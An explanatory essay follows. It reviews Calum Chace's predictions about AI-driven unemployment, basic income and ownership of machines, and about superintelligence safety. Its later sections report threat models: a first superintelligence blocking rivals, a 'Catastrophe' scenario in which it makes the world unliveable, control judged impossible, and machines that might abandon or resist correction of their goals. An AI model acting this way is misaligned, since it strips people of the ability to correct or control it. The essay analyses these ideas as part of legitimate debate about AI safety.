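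Another objection, made by Hanson, is that Chace relied mainly on impressive demonstrations. Hanson had made the same complaint about Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, which argued a similar case. People in every earlier automation boom had also seen impressive demonstrations and concluded that this time was different. Chace conceded in his own text that the major applications were "still waiting in the wings". The criticism was fair in 2016. It has less force now that companies use AI for a great deal of ordinary work, although widespread use does not amount to mass unemployment.

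Finally, Hanson rejected Chace's prediction of economic collapse. Chace had argued that unemployed people would buy less, that demand would fall faster than automation could cut prices, and that the economy would almost inevitably shrink. Hanson answered that markets need high average demand, and that the average can rise while the median falls. For example, if ten people each earn £30,000, and automation leaves nine earning £10,000 and one earning £400,000, the median income falls to £10,000 but the total rises from £300,000 to £490,000. If the rich person spends or invests the money, total demand rises. Demand could still fall if the rich saved much of their income and nobody borrowed the savings to invest, so Hanson's reply shows only that collapse is avoidable.

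Chace expected the contraction to become so serious that "something will have to be done". In 2025 he made a related argument, that the owners of the machines would have to share their income because otherwise they would have no customers. If Hanson is right, the owners could trade with one another, and an economy could prosper while most citizens were poor. Any pressure to change the system would then have to come from politics or conscience.

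### The bet on common sense

In May 2015, The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* reported that Hinton had predicted computers would have "common sense" within a decade. His team had won a landmark image-recognition contest in 2012. Android Authority (2015) explained that Google was trying to encode thoughts as sequences of numbers, called thought vectors, which Hinton thought could give computers common sense. Chace repeated the forecast in his 2016 book and argued that such machines were bound to have a profound effect on the job market.

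Hanson offered $5,000 against Chace's $100 that AI with full human-level common sense would not arrive within a decade. The offer almost certainly dates from July 2016. *The Economic Singularity* came out on the 18th, and on the 25th the computer scientist Daniel Lemire wrote in a blog post that Chace had recently placed the bet (Lemire, 2016). Chace confirms in *common-sense, Einstein* that he accepted, and gives the deadline as 23 July 2026.

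At those odds, the bet favours Chace if his chance of winning is higher than 100/5,100, or about 2%. Hanson was therefore taking a strong position, while Chace could sensibly have accepted even if he thought Hinton was probably wrong.

The two men did not try to define common sense precisely, and appointed Wood as judge. Chace described it as a mental model of the world that lets one predict what will happen if someone does something. He borrowed an example from Murray Shanahan of Imperial College. If a speaker throws a chair from a stage into the audience, people know that those in its path will raise their hands to protect themselves, and that the chair will probably cause some damage and certainly some upset. A machine without common sense would have very little idea what would happen.

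Neither man seems to have announced a result since the deadline passed, and the recent episodes listed for the London Futurists podcast do not include one. Today's language models can easily predict what happens to Shanahan's audience, so Chace has a good claim to the $5,000 on that test. But Hanson's offer specified full human-level common sense, and the discussion paper on Chace's own website supports Hanson on that standard. The paper, written around the time the bet expired, argues that AIs cannot yet take people's jobs mainly because they do not understand the world around them, which it calls "a lack of common sense".

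### From tasks to jobs

Chace also cited a 2013 study from the Oxford Martin School, *The Future of Employment* by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. According to giobel, he said it estimated that 45% of American jobs would disappear within 20 years, with transport and administration going first and professions such as medicine and law later. The study gives 47%, and it does not predict that those jobs will disappear.

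Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on descriptions of the skills involved and used it to estimate a probability for each of 702 occupations. "High risk" meant a probability above 70% that computers could do the work, perhaps within a decade or two. The 47% is the share of American employees who worked in high-risk occupations. Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and what customers will accept.

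The figure also treats each occupation as something a computer either can or can't do. Manyika's research at McKinsey separated tasks from occupations, and found that machines could do about half of all tasks but fully automate only about 10% of occupations. He told Platformer in 2026 that the share of tasks had since risen quickly, but the share of occupations in which machines could do at least 90% of the tasks was still under 10%. Many tasks depend on one another, so the slowest one limits how fast the whole job gets done. Manyika works for a company that sells AI and wants people to fear it less, though rival companies with the same interest have predicted enormous job losses.

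Many people could lose their jobs even if few occupations can be fully automated. If machines take over nine tenths of the working time in an occupation, the occupation survives, but one worker can do what ten did before. The other nine keep their jobs only if customers want about ten times as much of the product. Manyika thinks demand for software may be that elastic but accepts that demand for some other things is limited.

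### What has happened to employment so far

The most discussed evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used American payroll records from ADP to compare workers of different ages in occupations that were more or less exposed to AI. After generative AI came into wide use, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment changed more than pay did.

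Manyika doubts that AI caused much of this. He says the sharp declines began around October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and well before most companies had adopted it. He blames monetary conditions and the aftermath of the pandemic. The Stanford researchers accounted for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as higher borrowing costs, but that doesn't fully answer his objection, because a firm that is short of money may stop hiring beginners first.

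*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in Denmark, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots ought to be useful, to official records of earnings and hours. Users saved about 3% of their working time. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could work alone for hours, so the study is better evidence about chatbots than about the systems companies use now.

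The discussion paper on Chace's website acknowledges that the world's largest economies were still close to full employment in mid-2026. It also cites an academic forecast that AI will permanently reduce labour force participation, the share of people working or looking for work, by 13% by 2050. That would be a serious loss, but far short of a world in which most people cannot earn a living.

Chace does not regard full employment as evidence against his theory. In 2025 he argued that almost everyone will have work as long as some jobs can only be done by people, and that employment will collapse in an "avalanche" when machines learn those jobs too. This contradicts his 2016 account, in which unemployment grew gradually and reduced demand. The change also makes his theory hard to test, because he and Hanson now both predict low unemployment until shortly before machines can do every job.

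They would predict different paths in other respects. Chace expects people to have to change jobs faster and faster as the avalanche approaches, which labour statistics could show. Wages might give an even earlier warning. In the contracts and letters example, when the price of machine time falls from £100 to £50 an hour, everyone stays employed but the most a person can earn halves.

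## What Chace said should be done

Chace wanted researchers to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, and governments and the public to plan for an economy in which most people have no job. In a February 2016 interview with Danaylov, he said about the two singularities, "we have to get both of them right".

### Research on Friendly AI

Specialists were already familiar with Friendly AI, the subject of the closing part of *Surviving AI*. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the first AI that could rewrite itself beyond human ability to have almost absolute physical power. The outcome would then depend on how far a Friendly AI chose to use that power, for how long and why. Sivers copied a related idea from Chace's book, that the first superintelligence might stop anyone from creating a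 competitor. If so, people could not learn by trial and error and would have to do the research before building the machine.

Chace thought there was time to deal with the danger from AGI. In November 2015 he told Roell that AGI was possible in four to eight decades. He said there were four main organisations thinking hard about the danger, and that he was trying to raise awareness so that more clever people would join them. He did not tell her who should pay for the work.

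Chace gave Roell two examples of how hard it is to choose a goal for a superintelligence. People disagree about what wellbeing is, and each person holds goals that contradict one another, so a machine told to "enhance the wellbeing of humans" might do nothing, change the goal or produce something perverse, even though the goal sounds safe. "Make all humans happy" is a clearer goal but a worse one, because the machine could strap everyone into a small coffin, feed them through a tube and stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains forever.

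The coffin example assumes a machine that takes its instructions literally. Today's language models can easily tell that people who ask for happiness don't mean this, although a machine could understand the request and still not act on that understanding. The problem of wellbeing is harder to avoid, because even a machine that tried to do what people meant would have to choose between people who meant different things.

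### Asimov's laws

The best-known proposal for making machines safe comes from Isaac Asimov, who gave the robots in his stories three laws in the 1940s. A robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, allow a person to come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law. And it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two.

According to Sivers, Chace objected that a robot could never finish working out whether an action was harmless, because it would have to predict the consequences and give each a probability, and the law puts no time limit on the harm that counts. If every event can lead to ten others, looking 20 events ahead means checking 10²⁰ possibilities, which would take 100 seconds for a computer that checked 10¹⁸ per second. Looking 30 events ahead would take it more than 30,000 years, so the robot would never act.

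People face the same explosion of possibilities when they cross the road, but they ignore unlikely consequences and stop thinking when more thought would probably not change the decision. A robot could do this too, but then its law would require it to prevent only the harm it can reasonably foresee, and someone would have to decide what counts as reasonable. Chace's objection is therefore stronger evidence that the laws are incomplete than that a robot would freeze. It also applies mainly to the clause about allowing harm, since a robot with a simple ban on firing weapons would have far less to calculate.

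His other objection was that both people and the superintelligence would change, and would not want to be stuck with 21st-century moral ideas. He gave a good illustration in another context, in *Funding for dedicated organisation to study AI opportunity and risk*. The soap manufacturer William Lever built a model town in Cheshire to give his workers decent living standards, while his palm oil business in the Congo caused great suffering. Chace concluded that the morality of our time heavily affects what we do. A machine that had permanently adopted Lever's morality might still be running both businesses.

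A machine that can revise its moral ideas can also make them worse. Chace's approach requires a machine that lets people correct its goals but doesn't abandon good ones by itself. The objections to Asimov's laws are reasons to want such a machine, but they don't show how to build one.

### Merging with machines

Chace also considered making people more capable, so that machines would not leave them behind. Sivers noted the book's example of "centaurs", the chess champion Garry Kasparov's word for a person and a computer playing as a team. Chace said these teams played better than either alone. The book also covers Elon Musk's view that people must not let machines get much smarter than humans, and can prevent it only by at least partly merging with the machines.

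A centaur, meaning a person working with a computer, beats a computer alone only while the person still notices things the computer misses. When he wrote about work in July 2016, Chace rejected the economists' hope that people would always bring something special to a partnership with machines. The same reasoning applies to safety, unless merging with the machine changes the person as much as the machine improves.

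Chace later favoured a merger of that kind, writing in *The Four Cs* (2023) that the most hopeful future was to merge with a superintelligence, probably by uploading human minds into whatever hardware it ran on. People would live as long as they liked and would no longer be human. He and Wood, in *Catastrophe and consent*, an episode of their London Futurists podcast, distinguished between merging with a superintelligence to control it and merging because it had agreed to help. Musk's plan is meant to give people control, so the technology would have to be ready before the superintelligence was. Chace's version could come afterwards, but only if the superintelligence was already friendly, so it can't be what makes the machine safe.

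### Universal basic income

Chace argued for a UBI on the grounds that if most people cannot earn a living, a society cannot let them starve, so it must give them money they have not worked for. He called this "a sophisticated dole" in his interview with Roell.

Martin Ford had proposed a basic income in *Rise of the Robots*, but Chace thought Ford was daunted by how strongly Americans would oppose it. Chace was more optimistic. He accepted that American resistance to anything resembling socialism was almost religious, but expected it to give way quickly once nobody could deny that most Americans would become unemployable.

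The pandemic gave some support to Chace's expectation that Americans would agree on a universal basic income (UBI). In 2020 the American government sent money to most households within weeks, and Chace discussed the lesson of those payments in Future Around & Find Out's *What's Our Plan If AI Really Does Take All the Jobs?* (2026). But voters knew that the payments would stop and expected to go back to work. Chace, however, told the business writer Bernard Marr that people would see driverless vehicles taking other people's jobs, assume theirs were next, and panic, which would put "very nasty populist politicians" in power. That panic could come long before most people were unemployable, and so before he expected Americans to agree on a UBI.

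Whether a country could afford one depends on total income, which need not fall when most people's earnings do, as Hanson pointed out. Take again the ten people who each earned £30,000 before automation left nine with £10,000 and one with £400,000. Suppose that the government taxes all income at one rate and divides the money equally:

income after tax and UBI = earnings × (1 − tax rate) + average earnings × tax rate

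Average earnings are now £49,000. A tax rate of about 51% gives the nine £30,000 each, as before, and leaves the rich person with £220,000. This assumes that the tax does not make anyone earn less or move abroad. The tax would be high, but even the person paying most of it would have over seven times as much as before automation.

### The "gods" and the "useless"

Chace thought a UBI would leave several problems unsolved. People would have to find meaning without work, and society would need some way to decide who got the beachfront houses and the Aston Martins. He worried most about a society in which a minority owned all the AIs, and therefore almost everything else, while the majority took no part in the economy. He told Roell that this concerned him more than existing inequality. The owners would get the new technologies for improving minds and bodies first, and "might quickly become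 a different species". Chace used the historian Yuval Noah Harari's terms for the two groups, the gods and the useless, though he found the terms brutal.

For this to happen, a few people must own the machines, enhancement must work, the owners must keep it to themselves, and everyone else must be unable to stop them. The third condition is doubtful, because sellers of new technology usually want more customers. The price of a mobile phone, for example, fell until billions of people could buy one. Enhancement may be different if each improvement helps a person get the next one sooner. Someone who became much cleverer might then be far ahead by the time the original treatment was cheap.

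Voters might also be able to stop them. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that people who tolerate great wealth today might be less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats". A government could tax capital until the owners' wealth grew more slowly than the economy. If their wealth grew at 3% a year after tax and the economy at 5%, their share would halve in about 36 years:

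(1.03 ÷ 1.05)³⁶ ≈ 0.5

That is slow compared with Chace's "quickly", and it works only if the government can still make the owners pay. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten explains why making them pay might get harder. Workers can now refuse to work if the pay is too low. People without jobs have nothing to withhold, so politics and law alone would set their income, and a government could halve it. Wood, in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), thinks the few people who control nearly general AI systems deserve as much attention as controlling the AI.

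Broad ownership of capital would address part of Chace's worry. If every citizen held an equal share in the companies that owned the machines, dividends would replace wages, and there would be no separate class of owners. Citizens would have to receive the shares before the companies became enormously valuable, or the government would have to buy or seize them later. The government would probably also have to ban their sale, since people short of money would sell first and a few people would end up owning most of the shares again. A citizen with one share in fifty million would also have little say in what the machines do. The managers who direct them could still become Chace's gods, even if everyone had the same income.

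### A replacement for capitalism

Chace thought society would need a new form of economy, but he did not describe it. In September 2015 he wrote that capitalism and liberal democracy had served people "incredibly well", and that it was very hard to see what should replace them or how to make the change without turmoil. Ten months later he wrote that "we haven't even started sketching out" the new economy.

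Others have been more definite than Chace, but they disagree with each other. Aaron Benanav, a historian of automation, argues that handing out money is not enough to end scarcity. He wants to abolish private property and monetary exchange and have people plan production together. Tomas Pueyo writes in *AI: How Do We Avoid Societal Collapse and Build a Utopia?* that capitalism will probably survive, because producers learn from prices what people want. If many people bid for second homes by the sea, the price rises and AIs respond by building more coast.

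Pueyo's argument partly solves Chace's beachfront house problem, because people with equal incomes could bid for the houses, and those who wanted them most would pay most. The argument supports keeping markets, but it doesn't support any one pattern of ownership. A country could use prices to decide what its machines should make while every citizen owned an equal share of them. Chace's worry about a separate owning class is therefore a stronger reason to change who owns capital than to get rid of prices.

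### How his advice changed

*The Economic Singularity* first appeared in July 2016 with the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Death of Capitalism*, which Chace kept for the second edition in 2018. In 2020 he changed it to *Artificial Intelligence and the Promise of Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism*, a play on "fully automated luxury communism", a slogan that the British writer Aaron Bastani had popularised. Chace had become more hopeful about capitalism, but the publisher's description of the 2020 edition still says he thinks "an entirely new economic system" is probably necessary.

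He also began to ask for more than a basic income. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*, he discussed a "universal generous income". His 2023 article gives an idea of how generous, since he hoped that everyone could live like a wealthy retiree or an aristocrat. Many people in both groups enjoy life without a job, which also suggests an answer to his question about meaning. A larger payment would not make people less dependent on whoever set it.

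On superintelligence his views changed more. By the time he reviewed Wood's book *The Singularity Principles*, Chace, in *Taking back control of the singularity*, reported that a growing number of well-informed people thought superintelligence was much nearer than they used to. If they were right, he wrote, making it safe had become urgent. In 2023 Chace set out four scenarios, which he called the Four Cs:

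| Scenario | What happens | Chace's view in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cease | Everyone permanently stops developing advanced AI | Implausible, because cheaper computing would let rogue states, criminals or billionaires continue |
| Control | People constrain a superintelligence forever | Implausible, because an ant could not control a human |
| Catastrophe | A superintelligence dislikes, fears or ignores people and makes the world unliveable for them | A genuine risk, but not inevitable |
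| Consent | A superintelligence decides that people are harmless and of some value, and perhaps helps them flourish | The hopeful outcome, ideally leading to a merger |

Chace has also called the last scenario "Celebration" in the title of a video. "Consent" makes it clearer that the superintelligence decides.

Ceasing and control would both have to last forever, a difficulty Chace and Wood discussed in London Futurists' *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence* (2023). A ban with a 99% chance of surviving each year would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a century (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). This assumes that enforcement never improves, and a temporary ban could still be useful if it gave researchers time. By 2023, the two men thought ceasing looked more credible than it had a few years earlier, and considered it as a possible "Plan B".

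In 2015 Chace told Roell that people would largely determine whether the outcome was very good or very bad. If they can neither stop a superintelligence nor control it, the outcome depends largely on what it decides. His comparison with ants doesn't quite justify this shift from people to the superintelligence, because ants did not design humans. People would design at least the first AGI and could try to give it good goals before it surpassed them. That was the aim of Friendly AI, which doesn't require restraining a superintelligence afterwards and could make consent more likely. Chace did not give up on such research, and his podcast with Wood included a reason to keep working on a long-shot solution to control.

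In 2024 Chace co-founded Conscium, a company that tests AI agents and studies machine consciousness. He has discussed whether a conscious AI might be safer because it could feel empathy. In the May 2026 interview with Future Around & Find Out, he called himself an "apocaloptimist". He thought full automation could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, depending on whether people planned now for a world without jobs.

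### What institutions did

Less than three months after the launch of *Surviving AI*, research of the kind Chace wanted received a large grant. On 3 December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced that the Leverhulme Trust would give it £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The grant was to last ten years, and the centre would have partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). Chace called it great news, but there is no sign that he influenced the award. The trust had asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking", and Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre at Cambridge had developed the winning proposal.

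The grant averaged £1 million a year, a little over 1% of the £80 million that, by Chace's figures, the trust spent on research each year. Not all of it was for Friendly AI. The centre's founders also planned to study autonomous weapons and different kinds of intelligence, and the University of Cambridge's *Our Research* lists discrimination, consciousness and the transparency of algorithms among the centre's current subjects.

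Research on unemployment had started before Chace's book came out. In January 2015, as Chace noted in a review of the year, the Oxford Martin School set up a programme with Citibank's support to watch for signs of irreversible technological unemployment. Frey and Osborne led it. By May 2026, according to Future Around & Find Out, the big AI companies and their investors had stopped warning about job losses and wanted others to stop too. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz dismissed talk of a jobs apocalypse as "bad economics, and worse history". AI investors have an obvious interest in calming the public, but high employment in the largest economies has so far made their case easier to argue than Chace's.
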